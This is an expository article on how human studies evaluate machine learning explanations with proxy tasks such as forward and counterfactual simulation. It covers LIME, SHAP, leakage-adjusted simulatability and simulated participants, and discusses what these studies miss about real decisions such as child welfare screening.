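# Proxy tasks in human studies of machine learning explanations, and what they miss about real decisions

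## What explanations are for and what proxy tasks stand in for

An explanation of a machine learning model is information about why the model gave a particular output. Many people who make decisions about someone else's health or safety now see a model's prediction, and developers add explanations in the hope that these people will use the prediction well. Researchers often test explanations on a proxy task, which is simpler than the decision itself. In the proxy task called forward simulation, participants predict what the model will output, and researchers treat accurate predictions as a sign that the explanation works.

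### A decision with a score attached

Child welfare screening in the United States is one example. A teacher might phone the county because a five-year-old keeps coming to school with bruises. A team of caseworkers reads the report, usually the next day, and either screens the case in, which leads to an investigation, or screens it out, which leaves only a record unless someone refers the child again. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly going over the details.

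If the team wrongly screens a case out, a child may go on suffering and in rare cases die. Wrongly screening a case in puts a family through an investigation that can cause lasting distress and damage the parents' jobs and standing. In 2018, American agencies investigated 56% of the 4.3 million referrals they received and found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of those they investigated.

The model is a formula that a computer fitted to past cases. Its inputs, or features, are 461 facts about the child and the family, such as ages, earlier referrals and court involvement. Its output is a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will leave the home under a removal order within two years. The team still has to work out what this forecast implies for this morning's phone call. When the researchers had screeners try the score on old referrals, one team said it did not know enough about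 what the score meant to use it accurately. Teams sometimes ignored the score when it clashed with their judgment, and sometimes went back through the file to find what had raised it.

The researchers then designed a screen that explains the score by listing the factors behind it, with red bars for those that raise it and blue bars for those that lower it. The caseworker now has a file, a score and an explanation of the score, and must decide whether to act.

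### What kinds of explanation there are

The Colorado list is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to the output. Most feature attributions are post-hoc explanations, which a program computes after training for a model that people cannot read directly. Even a linear model, which only adds up weighted features, can be unreadable. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can take in hundreds of weights that all matter.

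Their own method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a single case, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and the prediction for this case among the features. In symbols,

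f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

where f(x) is the output for case x, φ₀ is the average prediction and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. In a complicated model the size of a contribution depends on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages over every order in which the features could come in. For a linear model with independent features the result is much simpler: φᵢ is the feature's weight times the difference between this child's value and the average value.

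Suppose, as a made-up example, that each past referral adds half a point to the risk score and the average child in the data has four. A child with two gets a contribution of 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1. Two past referrals sound like bad news, but the screen shows them as a blue bar because the child is compared with other referred children. The Colorado tool uses SHAP, and Zytek and colleagues describe a case like this, in which two past referrals lower the score.

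Example-based explanations show comparable cases and leave the person to see what they have in common. The Colorado project drafted a view that showed timelines of similar families. The screeners objected, and the researchers dropped the view from the decision tool. The screeners said their profession discourages judging a family by similar ones, since this can introduce bias and self-fulfilling prophecies.

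All of these methods are supposed to help someone do something. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses medical knowledge to decide whether to believe the prediction. They say the doctor is clearly much better placed with such an explanation. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim. Testing it requires comparing the decisions doctors make when they see the prediction and the explanation with those they make when they see only the prediction. The difference in decision quality is the explanation's incremental effect.

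### Three levels of evaluation

Few studies measure that difference directly. Researchers usually classify the alternatives using *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by how far they are from real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, as when doctors diagnose patients with a particular disease. The category also includes experts who do a shortened or partial version of their work. Zytek and colleagues describe their study as application-grounded. In it, 13 screeners made screening decisions on seven case descriptions, but the scores were based on synthetic data and the decisions affected no real families.

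Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, often non-experts, on a simplified task. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 online participants a series of jagged curves, each with a highlighted stretch, and had them predict whether a simulated classifier would label each curve A or B. The task doesn't correspond to any real job. The highlighting resembles a feature attribution, and the researchers wanted to know how accurate it has to be before people can learn anything from it.

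Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. A researcher measures a property of the explanation, for example by deleting the features it ranks highest and checking whether the model's output changes as much as it should. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have already validated that kind of model or explanation. Without such experiments, a good result shows only that the explanation has the measured property.

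They attach a condition to the human-grounded level: the simplified task must "maintain the essence of the target application". They do not define this essence, and they list as an open problem which features of the real task a designer has to preserve. They suggest that several things may matter, including the time available, the user's expertise, whether the user wants a general pattern or the reason for one decision, and what the formal statement of the problem leaves out. Most of these are easy to specify for the Colorado screeners, who have a few minutes, long training and one family to consider at a time. What the formal problem leaves out is harder to reproduce in a simplified task, because the model forecasts removal from home while the team has to judge whether this report calls for an investigation.

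They also proposed a way to replace the guesses with data. Researchers would fill in a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, and each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. Patterns in the table would then show which tasks need similar explanations. They acknowledge that the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. In the meantime, they ask researchers to match their claims to their evaluations. By that rule, a study like the one with the curves can support a claim about whether people understand a classifier, but a claim about better diagnoses or better screening needs an evaluation closer to the conditions in the clinic or the county office.

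### Three questions about the same child

Proxy tasks can closely resemble the decisions they replace. The difference is easiest to see when one family's file stays the same and only the question changes. For example, the file might describe a five-year-old with two past referrals and a model score of 14.

- Forward simulation: here are the file and the list of factors. What score will the model give?
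- Counterfactual simulation: the model gave this child a 14, and here is the list of factors. What would it give if there had been six past referrals instead of two?
- Actual decision task: here are the file, the score and the list. Do you send an investigator?

In both simulation tasks, the model's output is the correct answer by definition. If the model outputs 14, a participant who predicts 14 is marked correct, even if 14 is a terrible score for this child. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) gives a formula in which the participant forms an estimate from the case x and the explanation, and ideally that estimate equals the model's output, f(x). The formula does not include the child's actual situation. In the actual decision task, only that situation matters, and the caseworker may use the score or disregard it.

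Counterfactual simulation has more than one form. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, the participant says what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the researcher makes the change and the participant predicts the new output. They chose this version because predictions are easier to collect in bulk than creative answers. Recent work on explanations of language models, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses Hase and Bansal's version, while *Rules or Weights?* returns to having the participant make the change.

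Simulation tasks measure simulatability. Some authors define this as how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs, and others as how much an explanation improves that accuracy. Hase and Bansal value it because they think a person who can predict a model's behavior on new inputs understands why it produces its outputs.

Researchers can ask people both sorts of question about the same material. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used 24 photographs of plates of food. In one experiment, participants were told the true fat content and asked, "What will the AI decide?" In another, they decided for themselves whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, with a simulated system's recommendation and explanation beside the picture. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task.

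Even when a study asks participants for a decision, its realism also depends on who they are. Buçinca and colleagues could reasonably treat ordinary adults as the intended users of a nutrition aid, but the choice of participants is harder to justify in other studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) mentions participants who decided on college admissions although they had no such role in real life, and argues that people put less effort into tasks in which they have no stake. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI advice, 45% of the studies used tasks that were not relevant to the participants' expertise.

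### Why researchers use proxies anyway

Researchers have good practical reasons to use proxy tasks. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3, or £600 for all 200 before any fees to the recruitment platform, and the median participant finished in a little over 12 minutes. The Colorado project took a year of visits, interviews and video calls, and its entire pool was 19 screeners, 13 of whom took part in the final study. Such professionals are scarce, and experiments take time away from their casework.

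Larger samples also let a study detect smaller differences. With about 50 people in each group, Baer and colleagues calculated an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy. If 13 screeners were split into two groups and their scores varied as much, the difference would have to be about 25 points for the same chance, and few people expect a list of factors to improve decisions by that much.

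Proxy tasks also give researchers more control. To study the effect of inaccurate explanations, a researcher needs to know what the accurate one would be, and a real model does not come with that information. Baer and colleagues solved this by generating both the curves and the classifications themselves, which let them shift the highlighting away from the right place by exact amounts. In simulation tasks, the correct answer is available as soon as the model has run, whereas a county that screens out a case does not investigate it and may never learn whether it was right. Privacy is another obstacle to using real cases, and Zytek and colleagues gave it as their reason for using synthetic data even with the county's own staff.

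Their project also gives a small indication of what a convenient sample can and cannot stand in for. Before testing the screeners, they tested 12 data and social scientists with no experience of child welfare. The two groups agreed closely about the interface. Screeners found the list of factors helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, and the scientists in 90.7%. But the scientists reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One scientist had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the score. These are self-reports from two very small groups, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, but testing only the scientists would have shown which interface to build and given a poor idea of how caseworkers would use the score.

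Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a test of a "minimal requirement", the ability to predict the model, without claiming that it measures decision-making. They argue that if an explanation cannot help people predict the model under controlled conditions, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. On this view, failure on the proxy task is more informative than success.

That seems right for many uses of explanations, though probably not for all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical model that had picked up on patients' identification numbers, which correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. A doctor who sees "patient ID" at the top of a list of influential features has good reason to distrust the prediction, but may still be unable to predict the model's output for the next patient. So an explanation could be useful even if it fails the simulation test.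 It could also pass the test without improving decisions beyond what people would achieve with the score alone. Anyone using simulation results to choose a tool for a county office needs to know when success on the proxy is evidence that decisions will improve.

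## Forward simulation experiments with human participants

People can predict a model's output correctly without learning anything about the model from its explanation. Some know the subject well enough to guess what any decent model would output, and sometimes the explanation states the answer. Researchers who run simulation experiments put much of their design effort into ruling out these possibilities, so that they can attribute any remaining improvement to the explanation.

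### The procedure

Hase and Bansal developed the procedure that later studies have borrowed. One of their neural networks classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. Another used records about individuals to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy.

With the film reviews, a forward simulation test went like this:

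1. The participant studies 16 reviews. Beside each one are its true sentiment and the model's classification, but no explanation.
2. The researchers take the study reviews away and show 16 or 32 new ones, depending on how much time the participant has. The participant predicts the model's output for each.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 study reviews, which now come with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the model's output for the new reviews a second time.

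The share of correct predictions in step 2 is called Pre and the share in step 4 is called Post. The measure of the explanation is the difference:

Change = Post − Pre

If a participant gets 10 of 16 right in step 2 and 12 of 16 in step 4, Pre is 62.5%, Post is 75%, and Change is +12.5 percentage points. If another participant drops from 11 to 10, their Change is −6.25 points, and the average for the two is about +3. With 16 reviews, a single answer moves a participant's score by 6.25 points, so an average like this means little without many participants and many answers.

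The Pre round is needed because people do fairly well without explanations. Hase and Bansal's participants were right about 70% of the time on forward tests before they saw any. If a study reported only a Post accuracy of 72%, readers would credit the explanations with what participants had learned from 16 examples without explanations. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had included this comparison.

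One weakness of the procedure is repetition. By step 4, participants have read the study reviews twice and have already seen the test reviews. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but all ten of their groups received explanations, so there is no comparison group to measure how much people improve from a second pass. Luck can also distort the measure, since someone who has an unlucky first round will tend to do better in the next. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups whose Pre scores were above average or very close to it.

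A researcher can avoid the repetition by giving different explanations to different groups and comparing the groups, as Baer and colleagues did. This requires more participants because differences between people add noise to the comparison.

The counterfactual test has no study phase. The participant sees a review, its true sentiment, the model's output and an edited copy of the review, and predicts the model's output for the edited copy. In the Post round, the participant sees the same material again, along with an explanation of the model's output for the original review.

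### Explanations that contain the answer

Forward simulation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's original form is too easy with many explanation methods, because the explanation reveals the output. One of Hase and Bansal's LIME displays listed five words from a review with their weights and gave the total evidence as 0.41. That total approximates the probability of a positive classification, so anyone who reads it can tell that the model classified the review as negative. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies in which people predicted the model's output for the same inputs that were being explained.

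Their own solution, explaining some inputs and testing people on others, relies on memory. Participants could not look back at the study reviews while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. A forward test of this kind therefore measures participants' memory as well as the quality of the explanations.

Baer and colleagues kept the explanation on screen during the test. Their highlighting marked the part of the curve that decided the classification, but it looked the same for both classes, so participants still had to read the curve. The explanation also stays visible in counterfactual tests, but it belongs to the original input, whose output the participant already knows. The participant has to work out whether it still applies to the edited input.

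Explanations in ordinary language are harder to separate from the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation was that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." A reader can pick the model's answer from that sentence without looking at the question. Hase, Zhang and colleagues call this leakage. They estimate that even explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one collection of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in a collection of sentence pairs.

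Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault, and it would be odd to, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion. The trouble is that raw accuracy gives the same credit to an explanation that merely restates the output as to one that helps a reader connect the input with the output. Their correction starts from three questions about each item. Can an observer predict the model's output from the input and the explanation together? From the input alone? From the explanation alone? Write c(x, e), c(x) and c(e) for the results, each 1 if the observer is right and 0 if not. The effect of the explanation on one item is

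c(x, e) − c(x)

and the item counts as leaking if c(e) = 1. They average the effect separately over leaking and non-leaking items and then take the midpoint:

LAS = ½ × (average effect on leaking items + average effect on non-leaking items)

In a made-up set of 100 items, 90 leak, meaning that the explanation gives the answer away. The explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 100% on the leaking items and lowers it from 60% to 50% on the other ten. The average effect across all items is +35 points, and the leaking items account for all of the gain. The leakage-adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is the average of +40 and −10, or +15 points.

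A person who has answered an item once cannot easily answer it afresh with less information. Hase and colleagues used a trained language model as the observer for most of their measurements. Hiding the class names from software observers doesn't solve the problem either. When Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced the names with neutral labels in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the top-scoring explanation just revealed which name belonged to which label.

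### Keeping participants from solving the task instead

If a model classifies 81% of film reviews correctly, a participant who reads reviews perfectly can predict its answer on 81% of them by ignoring the model and giving the true sentiment. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test items in four equal groups: positive reviews that the model classified correctly, positive reviews that it got wrong, and the same for negative reviews. The model is then wrong on half the test, so this strategy scores only 50%. They told participants about the balancing and used a screening test to check that everyone had understood it.

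Balancing the items, so that the model is right on half and wrong on half, makes a high score more informative. If a participant scores 70%, at most 50 percentage points can come from items the model got right, so at least 20 must come from items it got wrong. The participant has therefore predicted at least 40% of the model's errors. Some of this may still be coincidence, because a sarcastic review can mislead both the participant and the model. This is another reason to measure participants' accuracy before showing them explanations.

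Selecting many cases that the model gets wrong makes its error rate far higher in the test than in use. A participant who does well understands how the model behaves on those cases, which is useful for someone who has to catch mistakes. But the participant's score is a poor guide to how often the model's output will surprise them in ordinary use.

Counterfactual tests need to balance edits that change the model's output with edits that don't. If small edits rarely changed the output, participants could do well by always repeating the output for the original input. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of both kinds of edit.

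Researchers also have to decide whether to show participants the true answer. Hase and Bansal showed it for the study examples and for the originals in the counterfactual test, so participants could see which outputs were mistakes and look for a pattern in them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed only the model's answer. Participants had only their own opinion of the truth, and the instructions warned them at length to guess what the model would answer even where they thought it was being unreasonable. Baer and colleagues simulated a classifier that was always right, so the true answer and the classifier's answer were the same. This kept the experiment simple, but a participant who solved the classification problem had automatically predicted the classifier. They suggest that a future study should vary the accuracy of the model and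 of the explanation separately.

None of these three experiments let participants skip an item. Skipping would inflate the score of an explanation method that gives a precise rule for a few cases and nothing for the rest, because participants would answer only where the rule applies. Hong and Roth's participants rated their confidence first and then had to choose yes or no, so those who had no idea marked the lowest confidence and guessed.

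### Making the edited inputs

A counterfactual test requires edited inputs, which Hase and Bansal generated with a program. For each original input, the program made 10,000 small variations, ran the model on all of them, and picked one at random from those that produced the required output. In the income records, it changed one to three randomly chosen facts to random new values. In the reviews, it replaced a few words, usually five at most, with words that tend to occur in similar contexts.

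The edited sentences can be strange. "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would read like this. They keep such sentences because the model will produce some output for them, and they want to assess all of the model's possible behavior. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well people know a model in general. Edits that resemble real cases would be more relevant to how well people will anticipate the model at work, and a program that samples at random will not reliably produce them.

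### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME. Anchor, a later method from LIME's inventors, gives a short rule, such as the presence of a particular word, under which the model nearly always keeps the same output. Prototype uses a model that classifies an input by its resemblance to stored examples, and shows the closest example and the features that mattered for the match. Decision Boundary changes an input step by step until the output flips, and shows the steps. The fifth, a Composite display, combined the other four.

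The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked in person, in spreadsheets, for $15 an hour. Ten came back for another test with different data and a different method. After three exclusions, two for failing the screening and one for rushing, the researchers had 39 complete or partial tests and 2,166 responses.

The table gives Change in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Every response appears in it twice, once under its type of data (reviews or income records) and once under its type of test (forward or counterfactual).

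| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

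Only two of the twenty intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on the income records and Prototype on the counterfactual tests. On forward tests alone, no method produced a clear gain, and three of the five estimates are negative. The two positive results are also weak evidence. If no explanation had any effect, twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still produce one false positive on average, and neither result remains significant after a standard correction for even ten comparisons.

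The results also don't show that the explanations are ineffective. The interval for the Composite display on film reviews runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. Hase and Bansal therefore ask readers to treat the results cautiously, and add that some of the methods may help by an amount their study could not determine.

One item they discuss shows how the explanations can fail. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the edited copy the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the output changed to negative. Anchor's explanation for the original was the single word "bittersweet". That rule applies only to sentences containing the word, so it gave participants no basis for predicting the output for the edited sentence. LIME gave five words with tiny weights and a large baseline in favor of a positive output, which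 implied that changing a few words would make no difference. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right after the explanations, and none of the methods improved on its Pre accuracy. Both explanations described what supported the original output, but participants needed to know what would change it.

The participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings had little to do with performance. On the income records, the Composite display had an average rating of 5.1, second only to LIME, but its measured gain was close to zero. Hase and Bansal also checked whether people were right more often on the counterfactual items whose explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for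 income records. A modest relationship is therefore possible, but these results give a developer no grounds for choosing an explanation method by asking people which one they like.

### Making explanations wrong on purpose

Comparing LIME with Anchor can show which helps more but not why, because the two differ in length, format and accuracy. Baer and colleagues varied only the accuracy, and they preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

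Each curve in their task was a random zigzag of 200 points with a hump or a dip added to one stretch of 30 points. A hump meant class A and a dip meant class B. The zigzag had humps and dips of similar size all along it, so the class was hard to see without knowing which stretch counted, and the highlighting supplied that information. In one group, the highlighting covered the right stretch completely, apart from a little deliberate blurring. In the other three, it was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. The participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, made 20 practice predictions with feedback on the classifier's actual output and then 20 test predictions without feedback.

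Average accuracy on the test was 69.0% with fully accurate highlighting, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Compared with fully accurate highlighting, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). The estimated drop at 85% was 6.6 points, but the interval ran from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so that comparison was inconclusive.

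Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold in these figures, with accuracy falling somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap and further errors in the highlighting making no difference. The second part of that reading is somewhat doubtful, because participants at 70% overlap were already within five points of guessing and their accuracy could hardly fall further. The test ruled out an additional drop of ten points, but a drop that large would have put them clearly below chance. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the data about as well.

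The averages also obscure a split between participants. With fully accurate highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test right, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Accurate explanations made high scores possible but did not guarantee them. Some participants seem never to have connected the highlighting with the curve underneath. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the classifier used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighted areas.

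Answers to the same question suggest that a high simulation score doesn't guarantee that someone can describe the model to a colleague. Of the 23 high scorers with fully accurate highlighting, 12 correctly named humps and dips, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues note that a rule about abstract curves is hard to put into words, so some of those last 11 may have known more than they wrote.

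Participants' ratings of their own understanding were unreliable here too. With fully accurate highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the system worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where participants' predictions were barely better than guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings and accuracy were moderately correlated when the highlighting was fully accurate (between 0.28 and 0.43, depending on the question) and mostly unrelated otherwise. If this holds more widely, ratings are least reliable when explanations are bad, which is when developers most need to detect a problem.

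Every group in this experiment saw some kind of highlighting. The results therefore show how much performance drops when an explanation gets worse, but not how much a good explanation helps compared with none. Nobody measured performance without highlighting, but it would probably have been close to chance because the decisive stretch was hard to find by eye.

### Language models that explain their own answers

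A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, but earlier work had raised doubts about whether such explanations reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Hong and Roth asked whether the explanations could still help people predict the model's behavior.

The part of the study with human participants used GPT-4 and 50 yes-or-no questions that take some background knowledge to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each question had seven follow-ups. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In the next phase, they also saw the model's explanation.

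The follow-ups came from seven sources, because Hong and Roth suspected that the way researchers construct them affects the result. Three language models wrote one set each. The other four sets each made one kind of change to the original: replacing a key term with a synonym or a broader term, changing a word like "all" to "some", adding background facts, or altering a premise, as in asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the sea if sea level were 4,000 meters higher.

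Overall accuracy went from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. Hong and Roth report no confidence interval for this difference. They used 100 questions for each kind of follow-up, or 700 in all, so the gain amounts to about 15 additional correct predictions. With two independent samples of that size, the difference would have a margin of error of roughly five points. The actual margin could be smaller, because both phases used the same questions, or larger, because answers from the same person tend to be correlated, but a true effect of zero is plausible. The human results therefore don't support Hong and Roth's claim that explanations consistently improve accuracy for people as well as for the language models they also tested. Adding background facts produced the largest gain, from 76% to 82%, while accuracy on the follow-ups written by language models was 53% in both phases.

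After reading the model's explanations, people predicted it correctly about as often as before, but their average confidence that they could predict it rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants' notes beside their predictions suggest how this happens. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. One participant read that a national program gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students and correctly predicted the model's answer to a question about guaranteed school lunches. Another read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a plausible detail led someone to abandon a correct first guess.

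The choice of follow-up question affected participants' accuracy more than the explanation did. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 82% of the model's answers when the edit changed a word like "all" to "some", but only 36% when it altered a premise, which is worse than guessing. Many of the easy items were close paraphrases, and people got them right by assuming that the model would give the same answer as before. Simulation scores from different sets of edited questions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and explanations.

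### What a good score establishes

If an experiment has a proper baseline, balanced items and no leakage, and Change is clearly above zero, it shows that seeing the explanations helped people like the participants predict this model more accurately on inputs like those tested. The studies so far suggest that this achievement is uncommon. Balanced items are useful because participants cannot score well on them without foreseeing some of the model's mistakes.

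Part of such a gain may reflect the subject matter more than the model. An explanation that mentions a relevant fact helps the reader answer the question, and any competent model is likely to give the same answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which used a language model as the predictor, one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers, though by a smaller amount. Experiments with people could separate the two effects by giving some participants an explanation from a different model.

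Baer and colleagues' defence of forward simulation as a minimal requirement applies to controlled settings like theirs, where participants have no knowledge of the subject to fall back on. Whether it holds for real decisions depends on what those decisions require besides prediction. Anyone who relies on it also needs to know whether an explanation failed or the study was too imprecise to detect a benefit, and most of the results above don't settle that. For example, LIME's gain of 5.7 points on forward tests was not statistically significant, but its interval extends to almost 15 points, which would be a large benefit in practice.

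Larger experiments could settle many of these cases. Baer and colleagues' comparison of 100% and 85% accurate highlighting had a margin of error of about eight points, and quadrupling the number of participants would roughly halve it.

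## Software in place of human participants

Quadrupling the number of participants is feasible for one comparison, but not for all the comparisons a developer might want to make. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that lists over 100 formulas for the qualities an explanation should have, including more than 23 for robustness. Testing 100 formulas on three tasks, with only ten people in each group, would take 3,000 participants. Some researchers therefore train a program to take the participant's place, and use human participants only to test the explanations that do well with the program.

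Forward simulation replaces the decision with a prediction about the model. Studies that use software in place of participants also replace the person making that prediction with a program. Their results support a claim about decisions only if both substitutions are sound. The studies in this section that check their programs against people test only the second substitution.

### Training a program on what a participant would see

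The method that Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call SimEvals has three steps:

1. The researcher builds a large set of questions. Each contains what a participant would see, such as a case and an explanation, together with the correct answer.
2. A learning algorithm trains on some of the questions, much as participants practice with feedback.
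3. The researcher measures the trained program's accuracy on questions it has not seen.

The researcher repeats this for each kind of explanation and once without any. If accuracy is clearly higher with one kind than with another, that kind contains more usable information for answering that question.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three use cases. One was forward simulation. Another, which they call counterfactual reasoning, was determining whether the model's output would rise if one feature of the case increased. The third was determining whether the model's training data contained a systematic fault. In one version of the fault, 10% of the people earning over $50,000 had their ages replaced with the average age, 38.

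For the second and third use cases, they also ran studies with people, recruiting 80 online workers for each and assigning 20 to each kind of explanation. Participants answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. The counterfactual question was whether a longer piece of furniture would cost more, given an item's height, length and price. In the table, GAM stands for generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can read each feature's contribution directly. The program's figures come from its largest setting (1,000 training questions for furniture, and 1,000 cases per question for the data fault), and the margins for people are 95% confidence intervals.

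| Explanation | Furniture, program | Furniture, people | Data fault, program | Data fault, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The large gaps between explanations appear in both the program's results and the human participants'. LIME was the only explanation that helped with the furniture question, but it did not clearly help in finding the fault, where SHAP and GAM did well. So a general ranking of at least these three methods would be a mistake.

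SHAP fails on the furniture question because of how it calculates contributions. In the earlier example, a child with fewer past referrals than average got a negative contribution, although another referral would still have raised the score. The sign of a SHAP value therefore doesn't show what happens when the feature increases. The weights in LIME's local formula show this directly, so even before running any tests, Chen and colleagues expected LIME to do better.

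The evidence for forward simulation is weaker. Chen and colleagues ran no new human study for it and instead used Hase and Bansal's results, in which participants were correct 81.9% of the time with LIME, 75.8% with Anchor and 70.7% without an explanation. The program produced the same order, scoring 94.2%, 89.2% and 82.3% after 16 training examples. But the human figures appear to combine forward and counterfactual tests, because the gains match Hase and Bansal's combined results for income records. On forward tests alone, Hase and Bansal found no clear gain from either method.

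The program also had an easier task than the people. When it predicted the output for a case, it saw the explanation of that same case, which gave away the output. Hase and Bansal's design had ruled this out. That is probably why the program reached 100% with LIME after 100 examples.

Even where the rankings agree, accuracy differs greatly between the program and people. With LIME, the program answered nearly every furniture question correctly. People averaged 69% and varied widely, which suggests that some worked out how to use the scores and others never did. The program's learning speed is also a poor guide to how quickly people will learn, because it depends on the type of program. With LIME, one type answered 93% of the furniture questions correctly after four examples, while another answered 48% correctly after 16 and 99.6% after 64.

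Chen and colleagues say that the program's accuracy does not measure how useful an explanation is to people, and that small differences in accuracy may not carry over to people. They intend the method to inform human studies rather than replace them, and it informed their study of the data fault. Using SHAP, the program scored 63% with one case per question and 84% with ten, so they concluded that participants would need to see many cases at once and showed them scatter plots of 1,000 cases.

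### Varying the properties of an explanation

A program that ranks LIME above SHAP leaves a developer no wiser about a method it hasn't tested. Nofshin and colleagues, whose Sim2Real study takes its name from moving between simulated and real users, wanted results that would transfer. They therefore compared properties of explanations. All their explanations were feature attributions, with a list of weights w for the features of a case x, and they defined three properties:

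- Faithfulness: how closely the weights reproduce the model's outputs near x. For a numerical output, the error is the average of (f(x′) − w·x′)² over nearby cases x′, where w·x′ means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results.
- Sparsity: how few of the weights differ from zero.
- Robustness: how little the weights change between similar cases. The measure is the largest value of ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖ among cases within a set distance of x, where w′ is the explanation of x′. Lower is better.

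These properties can conflict. Suppose the model's output rises steadily with some feature overall, but with small ups and downs along the way. A faithful explanation describes the up or down at the current case, while a robust one describes the general rise. The researchers built four kinds of explanation: one that only had to be as faithful as possible, one that also had to be sparse, one that had to be robust, and one that had to be both sparse and robust.

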